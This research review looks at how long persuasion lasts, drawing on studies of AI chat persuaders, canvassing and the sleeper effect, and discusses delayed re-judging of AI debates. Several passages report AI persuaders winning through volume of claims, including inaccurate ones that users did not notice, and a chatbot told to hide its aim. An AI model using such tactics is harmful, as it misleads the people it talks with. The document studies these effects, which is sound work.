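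Someone less interested in the topic relies on surface cues, such as the number of arguments or how credible the speaker seems. These cues can change their mind just as much at first. But the new view has few connections to anything else they know, and little supports it once they forget the cue.

The theory supports the prediction that judges who relied on physical evidence in the detective debates would keep their verdicts. It doesn't predict whether those verdicts were right, because people can convince themselves by thinking hard about a bad argument.

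The evidence that effortful thinking makes persuasion last is thin for such a well-known theory. Hill and colleagues note that a standard review of it covers only a few studies, some of doubtful validity. They also describe an online experiment about urban growth by the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman, in which the effect of strong arguments had mostly faded after 21 days. It lasted only in the small group who scored highest on a test of how much people tend to think things through. This fits the theory, but such people differ from others in many ways, and they were not randomly assigned to think harder.

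Other things can make persuasion last, too. In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers tried to slow the decay by repeating the message, having people write out their reactions, using a "gruff and stern" voice, and telling people that their peers had found the message convincing. These methods often worked. Writing out a reaction could plausibly deepen someone's thinking, but peers' opinions are a surface cue whose effect should wear off. So a lasting change doesn't prove that people thought about the arguments.

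### Judging as one goes and judging from memory

How long an opinion lasts also depends on when people form it. People who know they will have to evaluate something tend to update their judgment with each new point and store only the result, so the judgment can remain after they forget the reasons for it. People who don't expect to be asked have no stored judgment, so they form an opinion from whatever they can recall at that moment. That opinion lasts only as long as they keep recalling the same material.

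In 1996, the political scientist Milton Lodge and colleagues found evidence of running judgments. Participants read the policy positions of fictitious candidates. After a delay, they listed as many as they could remember and then rated the candidates. Their ratings matched the full set of positions they had read much better than they matched the few they could still list.

When the information arrived slowly, by contrast, the latest position dominated people's ratings. In a 2012 experiment by Mitchell, which Hill and colleagues also discuss, participants got one new position a week and gave a new rating each time. They had kept a running judgment of the earlier positions but didn't use it.

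Hill and colleagues think this distinction can explain an odd pattern in their results: the largest initial effects faded fastest. Ads moved voters more in the 2006 races than in the presidential race, and moved less-educated voters more than those with a middling education, but in both cases the larger effect faded sooner. Voters who care less about a race may be judging from memory, so the last thing they saw influences them strongly but briefly. This is a reasonable guess, but the study didn't measure how voters made their judgments.

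A debate judge is much more like a participant in Lodge's experiment than one in Mitchell's. The judge knows from the start that they will have to decide, and usually reads the whole debate in one sitting. So the judge probably forms a running judgment while reading, and the verdict may well last after the judge has forgotten the arguments.

This weakens the prediction that the effect of style will fade. If a debater's confident tone shifted the judge's running judgment during the debate, that shift is part of the stored result. Two weeks later, the judge can't correct for it because they have forgotten where it came from. Elaboration and running judgment can both produce a stable verdict, but only elaboration gives a reason to expect that the judge can still explain the verdict.

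### A conversation that lasted

The main case of lasting change from a brief encounter comes from door-to-door canvassing in Miami. Broockman and Kalla (2016) randomly assigned 1,825 registered voters who had filled in an online survey to a visit about either transgender people or recycling. Of these, 501 came to the door. In the conversations about transgender people, which took around ten minutes, canvassers told voters that they might have to vote on the county's law against discrimination, asked for their views, and showed a video with arguments from both sides. They then asked each voter to describe a time when others had judged them for being different, and to consider whether that helped them understand what transgender people go through. At the end, voters said whether the conversation had changed their minds.

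The follow-up surveys began three days, three weeks, six weeks and three months later. Broockman and Kalla disguised them as general opinion polls unconnected to the visit, with dozens of unrelated questions, so the results are unlikely to reflect a wish to please the canvassers. Voters who had talked about transgender people were more accepting of them in every survey. They rated their warmth towards the group about 10 points higher on a scale called a feeling thermometer. For comparison, Americans' average rating of gay men and lesbians rose by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012.

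At six weeks, everyone watched an advertisement attacking laws like the county's. Support for the law dropped in both groups, but the canvassed voters remained 0.40 points more supportive on a scale from −3 to 3. By three months the advertisement's effect had gone, but the effect of the canvassing conversation remained, with canvassed voters still 0.30 points more supportive.

In the first two follow-ups, the groups didn't differ in their support for the law. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many people in the recycling group didn't know the word "transgender", so from the six-week survey onwards they defined it in the question. They registered this reasoning before running that survey, but the evidence on the law still covers only the second half of the period. The change also shows how much a follow-up's result can depend on the wording of the question.

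Retention can't be calculated here because nobody surveyed the voters right after the canvasser left. The difference may have been much larger that afternoon and fallen steeply before the first survey, as the effect of the op-eds probably did. The experiment shows that a substantial effect remained from the third day to the third month.

Broockman and Kalla didn't test which part of the conversation made the change last, and they say they can't be certain it was active thinking. The canvassers deliberately encouraged such thinking, and an AI debate does some of the same things when it presents both sides and asks for a reasoned decision. But a visit from a stranger who asks about one's own painful memories is also unusual, and people may remember it for reasons unrelated to argument.

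### When the judge has heard both sides

Chong and Druckman studied competing messages over time in *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), with experiments on urban growth and the Patriot Act, the US surveillance law passed after the September 11 attacks. When days or weeks separated the two sides, most people gave more weight to the side they had heard last, because the effect of the earlier message had faded. People who tended to form judgments as they went gave more weight to the side they had heard first. Most people ended up with different opinions than if they had received the same messages together.

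Debate avoids much of this problem by putting both sides in one session. After a month, it will hardly matter that the judge heard one argument a few minutes before the other. The judge has also already heard the main objections, so hearing them again during the interval should do less damage than the sceptical articles did in the climate experiment. For both reasons, a verdict after a debate should be more likely to last than an opinion formed from a single op-ed, though no experiment described here tests that directly.

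When judges hear both sides, the lead can pass from one side to the other as the persuasion fades, which can't happen with a single message. Suppose side A moves judges 12 points its way, all through framing, and side B moves them 8 points the other way, all through new information, so A leads by 4 points. If the two effects add up and fade at the rates Coppock found for his weak and strong classes, then ten days later A has 2.2 points left and B has 4.6. B now leads by about 2.5 points, although the judges have learned nothing new. The starting numbers are invented and Coppock's rates are uncertain, but any large difference in how fast the two sides' arguments fade could reverse the lead. Here the reversal would favour the side that gave new information, but it would favour the wrong side if the truth depended on an argument that was hard to remember.

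Judges' reading during the interval could affect their later verdict as much as forgetting does. In most experiments on competing messages, researchers choose the messages people receive. Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012), in *A Source of Bias in Public Opinion Stability*, let participants choose their own information about health care policy, and the results differed sharply from the usual pattern of decay. Participants kept the view they had formed from the first message and resisted later ones. Judges who look up the question at home may do the same, and their verdict may then last because of the articles they picked.

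## How much of what an AI conversation changes is still there later?

Some of the change usually remains, but often less than half after a month. In the longest follow-up so far, about a seventh of an AI's effect on political views remained after five to ten months. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants rated a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated it again. The persuader was either an AI or a person, and participants didn't know which. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to world-champion debaters and professional fundraisers. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. A typical conversation took 14 minutes.

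In September 2026, the team invited everyone back. The 2,782 people who returned, about 69% of those who had discussed policies, rated the same positions again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, or 14% of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. People who had talked to an AI returned at a similar rate to those who had talked to a human, and the AI's 1.5-point lead remained when the team reweighted the data for dropout and calculated bounds. The team had not preregistered the follow-up but used the same statistical models as in the registered experiments.

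A separate experiment measured behaviour by letting people give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking about the charity with an AI or a professional fundraiser. Those who talked to the AI gave 21 pence more than the comparison group, and those who talked to a fundraiser gave 7 pence more. About four and a half months later, participants got another £1 and the same choice, and neither effect was detectable.

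Hackenburg and colleagues argue that inattentive answers or a wish to please the researchers can't easily explain effects that last for months. That seems right for the 1.9 points that remained, but the argument doesn't apply to the 11 points that disappeared, some of which may have come from politeness rather than persuasion.

They also consider whether AI persuasion should fade faster than human persuasion. The AI sent long messages almost instantly, which may have left people less time to think of objections, and according to the elaboration likelihood model, views formed with less thought fade sooner. The AI's effect didn't detectably fade faster in this experiment, but the estimates are very uncertain. The confidence intervals allow for retention of 3% to 26% for the AI and zero to 26% for the humans.

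### More claims, accurate or not

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it supplied. Hackenburg and colleagues used an automated system to extract the factual claims from each conversation and check them against web sources. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims.

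Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

To test the explanation, the team limited an AI to messages about as short and slow as those of the elite debaters. It then made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and its effect dropped by 4.2 points, which put it level with debaters who had trained against the AI. The limits also changed the length and speed of the messages, so the test doesn't prove that making fewer claims caused the drop. But other experiments also suggest that factual claims matter. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, telling a model to supply facts and evidence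 made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to persuade, and the techniques that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. In a Canadian election experiment by Lin and colleagues, an AI arguing for the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre raised his vote share by 7.2 points normally and by 2.5 when told to avoid facts. The instruction made no such difference when the AI argued for his opponent, Mark Carney.

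In Coppock's model, new information should last longer than framing, but a false claim is also new information to the listener. If a judge believes an invented statistic, it may stay with them as long as a real one, which complicates the prediction that reasons will outlast impressions.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three reasons why making more claims could be more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include an argument that a particular person finds convincing, or people might take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations. A follow-up might, because an impression of quantity should fade faster than a specific argument that someone found convincing. For delayed re-judging, it matters more whether the effects of accurate claims last longer than those of inaccurate ones. The link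 they found between claims and persuasion concerns the immediate effect.

### One and two weeks later

The steepest early drop was in an experiment on political hostility. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026), 1,104 Democrats chatted with an AI for five minutes. For about half, the AI played a typical Republican and discussed environmental policy. For the rest, it debated whether cats or dogs are better. The AI Republican raised Democrats' warmth towards Republicans by 9.8 points on a 100-point scale. A week later, when 84% of participants returned, the effect had fallen to 1.0 point and was no longer statistically significant.

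That means 11% of the effect remained. But many people had rated Republicans at or near zero, which makes averages a poor summary, so the researchers also compared people's rank order. By that measure, 21% of the effect remained, which was statistically significant. Most of the warmth had gone by both measures. It seems fair to report both, because the averages were the planned analysis and the rank comparison was a modified version of a planned check.

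Changes in moral judgments appear to have lasted better. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with an AI and judged it again. One version of the AI reasoned from moral rules (deontology), and the other from overall consequences (utilitarianism). Two weeks after that, participants judged the dilemmas a third time, alone.

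In half of the dilemmas, a harmful act would bring a greater benefit. In the other half, the act was similar but the benefit was smaller. Someone who rejects the harm in both halves is following a rule, while someone who accepts it only when the benefit is large is weighing consequences. Comparing the two halves therefore gives each person two separate scores, one for each way of thinking. These are the differences between the two AI groups, calculated from their average scores:

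| Score | After the discussions | Two weeks later | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 0.90 | 0.52 | 58% |
| Consequence-based | 0.94 | 0.77 | 82% |

Lyu and colleagues conclude that people had internalised the AI's arguments, and that consequence-based thinking lasted better than rule-based thinking. The data don't fully support either conclusion. Participants had judged each dilemma immediately after discussing it, so two weeks later they could have repeated some answers from memory. The rule-based score fell by 0.23 in the group that had talked to the rule-based AI, and the consequence-based score fell by 0.16 in the other group. Only the first fall was statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the two falls differ from each other.

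The experiment also had no group that judged the dilemmas without an AI. Two fifths of the narrowing in the rule-based gap came from rising rule-based scores among people who had talked to the consequence-based AI. Without such a group, we can't tell whether these people were recovering from the AI's influence or whether their scores would have risen anyway.

Of the effects still statistically significant at follow-up, the best retained came from a conversation that didn't argue for a position on any issue. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, Mahjabin and Baten (2026) had an AI teach people about intellectual humility, the recognition that one's beliefs may be wrong. The AI asked them to apply the idea to examples and then come up with their own. This raised people's ratings of their own humility by 0.19 points on a seven-point scale compared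 with an unrelated conversation of the same length, and the difference was still 0.19 two weeks later.

With 400 participants and such a small effect, the experiment could have missed a substantial decline. The confidence interval for the change between the two measurements includes both a loss of about half the effect and a gain of the same size. The experiment also relied on participants' descriptions of themselves. After a conversation about why humility is good, people may describe themselves as humbler without being any readier to change their minds, and that shift in self-description could last as long as a real change would.

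*Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of conversation. The most effective was a role-play in which the AI guided people through scenes such as leaving home or arriving at a border and asked what they would think and feel. In the experiment with a follow-up, which had 554 British participants, the role-play's effect on willingness to support refugees was 7.7 points immediately and 5.9 points two weeks later. Its effect on agreement with pro-refugee policies was 7.6 points immediately and 9.6 points two weeks later. Neither of the later effects was statistically significant after a correction for testing several kinds of conversation.

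Unlike most of these experiments, this one didn't ask for people's views before the conversation. Bashardoust and colleagues chose this design so that an earlier answer wouldn't influence participants, but it made the estimates less precise. Participants still answered straight after the conversation, so they could have remembered those answers two weeks later.

### One month and beyond

The best evidence at one month comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, which studied conversations with GPT-4o about UK political issues. Between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained, which was clearly distinguishable from zero.

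In the election experiment by Lin and colleagues, 26% of the effect on candidate preference remained. For likelihood of voting, 42% of the effect remained among Harris supporters and 36% among Trump supporters. None of these remaining effects was statistically significant, and the initial effects on voting likelihood were only about two points.

The experiment on the killing of Charlie Kirk can't provide a retention figure, because Costello and colleagues didn't ask about the Kirk theories again at follow-up. In the first session, the debunking conversation reduced people's belief in their own theory by 7.5 points compared with the chat about pets. About a month later, the researchers asked about a new event, a deadly attack on a church in Michigan, and found that the earlier debunking made no detectable difference to conspiracy beliefs about it. Its effect on belief in other popular theories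 was small and uncertain.

A similar experiment after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 was more successful. When another gunman targeted Trump two months later, 270 of the original believers answered questions about the new incident. Those who had received the debunking had about half the odds of saying that only a powerful few would ever know the truth. This measures whether people applied a lesson to a new case rather than whether they kept a belief, but nobody could have answered by remembering what they said last time.

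Both experiments build on *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), which followed participants for two months and reported a lasting reduction in belief. Later variants found that the effect came mainly from facts and evidence, and that the method also worked when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. Another version, described by ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, recruited 1,224 people who believed at least one antisemitic conspiracy theory. The same approach can also make people believe conspiracy theories, so a lasting effect is not evidence that the AI was right.

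*Durable attitude change using active processing* (Sheen, 2025), a master's thesis from the University of Waterloo, followed people for longer. It asked Americans whether it should be legal to buy and sell kidneys, a question with no agreed answer. GPT-3.5 argued in favour, using appeals to the general good, moral duty, emotion or a story. A comparison group wrote a paragraph explaining their own view, to test whether thinking about the question was enough to change people's minds.

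All four styles shifted opinion at first, and most of the changes were still there after a week. At seven weeks, only the stories had a clear effect on their own. This is weak evidence that the effect of stories lasts longest, because the thesis found no reliable difference in persuasiveness between the styles, and the sample had shrunk from 632 people to 449, or about 90 in each of the five groups. The effect of stories may have just reached statistical significance while the others did not. At eighteen weeks, with only 350 people left, there was still a change when Sheen combined the four styles.

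Sheen attributes the lasting change to the active thinking that a conversation requires. That is plausible, but the kidney experiment couldn't test it because nobody read the same arguments without a conversation. Corbett and Tangen did compare conversation with reading, using psychology myths. Belief in the myths rebounded about as much among people who had talked to the AI as among those who had read a textbook passage.

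In a second experiment, on free trade, people who vividly remembered their conversation with the AI had changed their views more. How accurately they remembered the argument made no difference. If debate judges are similar, a judge who stands by a verdict weeks later may remember the debate vividly without remembering the arguments accurately. But this is a correlation, and being persuaded might also make a conversation more memorable.

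### Why the figures differ so much

The table below compares the results. It describes the kidney experiment's finding in words because the thesis abstract reports which effects lasted but not how large they were.

| Interval | Topic | Outcome | Retention | Later effect statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | Chat with an AI "Republican" (Lira Luttges and colleagues) | Democrats' warmth towards Republicans | 11% (21% by rank) | Only by rank |
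| 2 weeks | Moral dilemmas (Lyu and colleagues) | Rule-based score | 58% | Yes |
| 2 weeks | Moral dilemmas (Lyu and colleagues) | Consequence-based score | 82% | Yes |
| 2 weeks | Intellectual humility (Mahjabin and Baten) | Self-rating | About 100% | Yes |
| 2 weeks | Refugee role-play (Bashardoust and colleagues) | Willingness to support refugees | 77% | No |
| 2 weeks | Refugee role-play (Bashardoust and colleagues) | Agreement with policies | 126% | No |
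| 1 month | UK political issues (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*) | Agreement with a position | 36–42% | Yes |
| Over 1 month | 2024 US election (Lin and colleagues) | Candidate preference | 26% | No |
| Over 1 month | 2024 US election (Lin and colleagues) | Likelihood of voting | 36–42% | No |
| 7 weeks | Legal kidney sales (Sheen) | Attitude | Some | Only for stories |
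| 18 weeks | Legal kidney sales (Sheen) | Attitude | Some | Yes, all styles combined |
| 4.5 months | Charity (Hackenburg and colleagues) | Donation from a £1 bonus | None detectable | No |
| 5–10 months | UK policies, AI persuader (Hackenburg and colleagues) | Agreement with a position | 14% | Yes |
| 5–10 months | UK policies, human persuader (Hackenburg and colleagues) | Agreement with a position | 5% | No |

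These figures shouldn't be joined into a single decay curve, because they come from different people discussing different subjects with different AI models. Joined in order, they would suggest that persuasion nearly vanishes after a week, recovers after two, and then fades again. Leaving out the first row would make the curve look much more natural, but the remaining figures still wouldn't be comparable.

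The two most similar studies are *The Levers of Political Persuasion* and the newer work by Hackenburg and colleagues, since both measured agreement with UK political positions. If 40% of the effect remained after one month and it kept shrinking at that rate, about 0.01% would remain after ten months. The newer study found that 14% remained, which suggests that part of the effect fades slowly or not at all. Even this comparison is rough, because the earlier study covered 707 issues and the later one covered ten and used newer models.

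Some of the variation is probably noise. For refugee policies, where the later effect was 126% of the immediate one, the confidence interval for the later effect runs from 0.7 to 18.5 points, or from about a tenth of the immediate effect to more than twice its size. That interval is too wide for the difference between 126% and 77% to support a theory.

Estimates of how much of the change lasts also depend on which outcome researchers choose and how they analyse it. The clearest example is the experiment on political warmth, where the same answers gave both 11% and 21%. The comparison group matters too. Lyu and colleagues compared people whom two AIs had pushed in opposite directions, while most of the other studies used a neutral conversation as the comparison.

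Changes to factual beliefs may last longer than changes to policy attitudes. In the experiment on psychology myths, 57% of the AI's effect remained after two months, a larger share than remained one month after the policy conversations. But no experiment here randomly assigned people to be persuaded about a fact or a policy, and the policy conversations were also full of factual claims.

Another possibility is that strong prior commitments pull people back to their earlier views. Lira Luttges and colleagues expected their effect to fade because people build political attitudes over years and the media presumably reinforce them every day. Few people have spent years defending a position on kidney sales. But in their experiment, the effect that remained after a week was concentrated among the most extreme partisans, the opposite of what this explanation predicts. The planned test for a difference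 by extremity wasn't significant, so this is weak evidence either way.

The effects of longer conversations might also last better. Participants in the moral dilemma experiment each exchanged about 49 messages with the AI, far more than anyone could in five minutes with the AI Republican. But Lira Luttges and colleagues also followed up an experiment that used ten-minute chats, and found about the same effect after a week as with five-minute chats. The two chat lengths were tested in separate experiments with somewhat different instructions, so this comparison isn't conclusive.

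Researchers have randomly varied who does the persuading and the style of conversation, but so far neither has made a clear difference to how much of the change lasts. The effects of topic, commitment and length remain conjecture.

### One side or two

Nearly all of these experiments had a single AI and no opponent. Some of the AIs, such as the one that taught intellectual humility, weren't trying to win an argument. A debate judge hears a reply to each argument, which could change how much the judge is persuaded and how long the persuasion lasts.

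An opponent has a reason to expose false claims, which participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments rarely noticed on their own. If the judge accepts the correction, the false claim should do less damage, immediately and later. But the opponent can make 37 claims of its own, and the judge may have no better way to check those. Strict word limits would reduce the advantage of volume, as they did for the AI that had to write like a human debater, but both debaters could still choose claims for how convincing they sound.

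The retention figures give a rough idea of how many judges a follow-up would need. In Liu and colleagues' detective debates, moving the slanted rhetoric from one side to the other changed verdicts by about 17 percentage points. If 40% of that remained after a month, the difference would be about 7 points, and an experiment would need around 830 returning judges in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. If only 14% remained after ten months, the difference would be 2.4 points, and the experiment would need around 6,800 in each group. The original experiment had 369 people in total.

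## Can an argument the judge dismissed gain force later?

A dismissed argument can gain force later, though the effect is usually small and researchers have found it reliably only under narrow conditions. Psychologists call this the sleeper effect. People give a message little weight at first because of a discounting cue, such as a distrusted source or a note saying that the message is false, and its influence grows later. In a debate, the opponent's rebuttal could act as a discounting cue. A judge who later remembers a claim better than its rebuttal might move towards the side they had rightly rejected, and the delay would then make the verdict worse.

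### Three patterns that look alike

Researchers first found the effect while studying propaganda. During the Second World War, the psychologists Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield asked American soldiers for their opinions five days or nine weeks after an army film was shown. The difference in opinion between soldiers who had seen the film and those who hadn't was larger after nine weeks. One explanation they offered in 1949 was that people forget where they heard something sooner than what they heard.

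A rise in agreement can have other causes, so Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, separate three patterns. Telling them apart takes two further groups, one that gets no message and one that gets the same message from a trusted source. These invented ratings on a 100-point scale show the difference, with the first answer on the left of each arrow and the later one on the right:

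| Pattern | No message | Trusted source | Distrusted source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute sleeper effect | 50 → 50 | 62 → 57 | 50 → 56 |
| Relative sleeper effect | 50 → 50 | 62 → 55 | 53 → 53 |
| Fading boomerang | 50 → 50 | 62 → 55 | 44 → 50 |

In the absolute sleeper effect, people come to agree more with a message they had discounted, and their agreement rises more than that of people who never saw it. In the relative effect, the discounted message only keeps more of its influence over time than a trusted one does. A boomerang message at first pushes people away from its own conclusion. As that reaction fades, their agreement rises only to where it would have been without the message.

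Only the absolute effect would move a judge towards an argument they had rejected. The argument's immediate effect can be zero, as in the top row, so a debate experiment would have to report the absolute effect in points rather than as retention.

### Why a discounted message might recover

Hovland and Weiss soon found evidence against Hovland and colleagues' idea that people forget a message's source. In their 1951 test, most people could still name the source at the follow-up. They proposed instead that people can remember both the message and its source but no longer link them, which they called dissociation. Someone might remember a statistic about car bans, and also remember that a lobby group once published a misleading report, without connecting the two when asked about car bans.

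The two ideas are hard to separate, because a person who can't name the source may have lost the memory or may only need a better prompt. Hovland and Weiss also pooled their memory results across topics, including topics that showed no sleeper effect. Kumkale and Albarracín found 11 datasets that recorded how many people remembered the discounting cue. The sleeper effect was weaker when more people remembered it.

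Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues (1988), in *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects*, offered a third explanation, differential decay. They treat the message and the cue as two opposing communications, each of which fades at its own rate. If the message starts with strength $M$ and half-life $h_M$, and the cue with strength $K$ and half-life $h_K$, one simple version of the idea is

$$\text{net effect}(t) = M\,2^{-t/h_M} - K\,2^{-t/h_K}$$

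Suppose a message and the cue to doubt it start with equal and opposite effects of 10 points, and the message has a half-life of 30 days and the cue one of 5 days. The net effect is zero at first, 5.4 points after ten days, nearly 6 after two weeks, 4.8 after a month and about 1 after three months. It rises at first, even though both influences only shrink, because the cue fades faster than the message. A debate's lead could pass from framing to information in the same way.

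Across the studies that Kumkale and Albarracín reviewed, the length of the delay made no clear difference to the size of the effect. So the evidence doesn't confirm what the equation implies, that a follow-up at two weeks could catch a drift that one at three months would miss.

### What the experiments found

By the 1970s the sleeper effect had a poor reputation. Gillig and Greenwald ran seven tests with 656 people in 1974 and found only the relative version. In 1978 Gruder and colleagues replied that most experiments couldn't have detected the absolute version because they didn't meet the four conditions it requires. The message has to be persuasive on its own, and the cue has to cancel that persuasion completely. People then have to stop connecting the cue with the message, and this has to happen before the message's own effect has faded.

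Gruder and colleagues had people read an article against a four-day working week and underline its main points. They then told the readers in a note that the article was false, and had them rate how trustworthy its source was before giving their own opinion. The absolute effect appeared only when all four conditions held.

Pratkanis and colleagues looked for a procedure that would reliably produce the sleeper effect, in which a message people first discounted becomes more persuasive later. In 16 computer experiments, people read short messages on topics such as free school textbooks or statehood for Puerto Rico. A discounting cue, which gave them a reason to doubt the message, came before, with or after it, and the delayed question came later in the same session. Only 5 of the 26 tests were statistically significant, and 4 of those had the cue after the message. Some of these results didn't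 replicate, including one where the team repeated the experiment almost exactly and found no effect.

Their seventeenth experiment reused the article on the four-day week, with 400 students. Some of them then read an editor's note stating that a new study had shown the article's conclusion to be false and the opposite to be true. For these readers, the article also ended with pushy phrases meant to irritate them. At first, their opinions were close to those of students who had read something unrelated. Six weeks later, the researchers phoned 294 of the students for what seemed to be a separate survey. Readers who had seen the note after the article had moved towards the article's position, while those who had seen it first showed no such shift. Only 8.4% could recall the note's content.

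Among students who read the article without the note, the article's influence had fallen so far by six weeks that Gruder's fourth condition, taken literally, wasn't met. Pratkanis and colleagues attributed this to an imprecise estimate, which is reasonable given the size of the groups.

Kumkale and Albarracín then combined 72 sets of data from 24 reports. The table shows how far opinions moved towards the message between the first measurement and the later one, in standard deviations ($d$):

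| Group | Change over time | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Message with a trusted cue | −0.21 | −0.27 to −0.15 |
| Message with no cue | −0.11 | −0.21 to −0.02 |
| Message with a discounting cue | +0.08 | 0.03 to 0.13 |
| No message | +0.08 | −0.02 to 0.20 |

On a 100-point scale where ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, −0.21 is a fall of about 5 points and +0.08 a rise of 2. The rise after a discounting cue is statistically significant, but it does not establish an absolute sleeper effect, because people who had seen no message moved by the same amount. On average, then, the effect is relative: trusted messages became less persuasive while discounted ones stayed about as persuasive as before. The figure for people who saw no message comes from only 13 sets of data and is compatible with no change, so a small absolute effect is still possible.

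The average effect is weak partly because most of these studies didn't meet Gruder's conditions. In more than half the datasets, the cue came before the message. A reader who already distrusts the source may skim the arguments, which leaves nothing to recover later, or may find them convincing anyway and ignore the cue. In other studies the cue came after the message but didn't cancel it, so people were persuaded at once and the persuasion then faded as usual. The typical group that received a discounting cue had 27 people, too few to detect a small effect.

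When the cue came after the message, and readers had both the ability and a reason to think about it, the rise was about 0.25 standard deviations, significantly more than the 0.08 among people who received no message. If judges' leanings followed a bell curve and split evenly between two sides, a shift of 0.25 would turn 50–50 into about 60–40, or about 57–43 after subtracting the 0.08. That 7-point shift would be nearly as large as the 8.6-point effect of slanted rhetoric in Liu and colleagues' detective debates.

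However, the 0.25 comes from a narrow set of experiments. Kumkale and Albarracín listed ten sets of data with a personally relevant topic and a cue at the end. Seven came from Gruder and colleagues, and two from the experiment in which Pratkanis and colleagues reused their materials. Most of them used the article on the four-day week. Gruder and colleagues also tried a message about a traffic law, which produced no sleeper effect. Kumkale and Albarracín checked that their conclusions held without Pratkanis and colleagues' experiments, but the data still rely heavily on one article, so it is uncertain how far the effect extends to other arguments.

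The kind of cue may also matter. The rise was 0.22 with notes declaring a message false, but only 0.02 with distrusted sources. However, all the notes came after the message, while most of the distrusted sources came before it. When distrusted sources were revealed at the end, the rise was 0.09, and the remaining difference between notes and sources wasn't statistically significant.

### The speaker can outlast the argument

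All these explanations assume that people remember the arguments longer than they remember what they thought of the source. Albarracín, Kumkale and Poyner-Del Vento (2017), in *How people can become persuaded by weak messages presented by credible communicators*, showed that people can also remember the source longer than the arguments. In their first two experiments, students evaluated a fictitious party running for student government. Some saw strong proposals from candidates who didn't seem credible, while others saw credible candidates make weak proposals, such as putting cameras in the registrar's office so that students could check the queue from home.

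Strong proposals from poor candidates gained support over time when the researchers had directed students' attention to the proposals, while weak proposals from credible candidates gained support when attention had been on the candidates. The changes matched what people remembered better. The delay in these experiments was only about 45 minutes, but a third experiment on another topic showed the same pattern after two weeks.

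A judge could therefore notice that a debater's case is weak, vote against the debater, and weeks later remember mainly that the debater sounded knowledgeable. Impressions of the speaker don't always fade first, contrary to the simplest prediction behind delayed re-judging.

A message's style can also make people doubt it. PsyPost's *shocking headlines spark initial doubt but eventually build belief* describes research by Xiaoyu Zhou and colleagues on headlines that open with words such as "Warning!" or "Shocking!". They proposed that such openers work as discounting cues, which readers later separate from the content. If they are right, a debater that loses because of its bombast could gain from a delay, even if people like the bombast no better than before.

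### Warnings that wore off

Older experiments suggest that presenting the cue first should protect people. Grady, Ditto and Loftus (2021) tested this with political news in *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*. They showed Americans 15 headlines, three of which they had invented, and asked them to rate each one's accuracy from 1 to 5. One group saw a warning before each invented headline, another saw it underneath, and a third saw it only after giving a rating. Two weeks later, 418 people completed a second survey that showed the headlines without warnings.

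The warnings worked at first. People who gave their ratings before any warning rated invented headlines that suited their party 0.63 points more accurate than ones that suited the other party. The gap was 0.22 when the warning appeared underneath and 0.08 when it came first, and neither gap was statistically significant. Two weeks later the gap was about 0.50 overall and didn't differ detectably between the groups. People then judged an average of 1.36 of the three invented stories to be true, although the researchers had told everyone at the end of the first session that all three were made up.

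Grady and colleagues had expected the early warning to hold up best. It did slightly better than the warning underneath but no better than the one afterwards. This fits poorly with the rule that a cue has to follow the message and suggests that an early warning can wear off too.

Everyone received some kind of warning, so we don't know how much of the warnings' effect survived. The second survey also showed people the headlines again, and familiarity alone can make a headline seem truer. In the group that received the early warning, people who remembered seeing a headline believed it more.

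Some of what came back was the readers' own leanings. Their ratings of the true headlines showed a similar partisan gap from the start, and that gap stayed the same over the two weeks. A debate judge who sets a preference aside because of a good rebuttal might return to it in the same way, without remembering anything either debater said.

### Labelling the AI and revealing its purpose

Since August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are talking to an AI. So far, such labels have made little difference as discounting cues. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an AI had written it, told others that a human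 expert had, and didn't tell the rest who had written it. Support for the policies rose by 9.7 points on average, and the labels didn't significantly change this increase.

Revealing what the AI was trying to do had a much larger effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy:

| What people learned about the chatbot | Average shift towards its position |
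|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.6 points |
| That it was an AI | 13.1 points |
| That it was an AI, its aim and its instructions | 6.3 points |

The fullest disclosure named the position the chatbot would argue for and quoted its instructions, including the one to hide its aim. People who saw it reported arguing back more in their heads and found the conversation more manipulative. The plain label probably failed because nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI (98% or 99% in all three groups).

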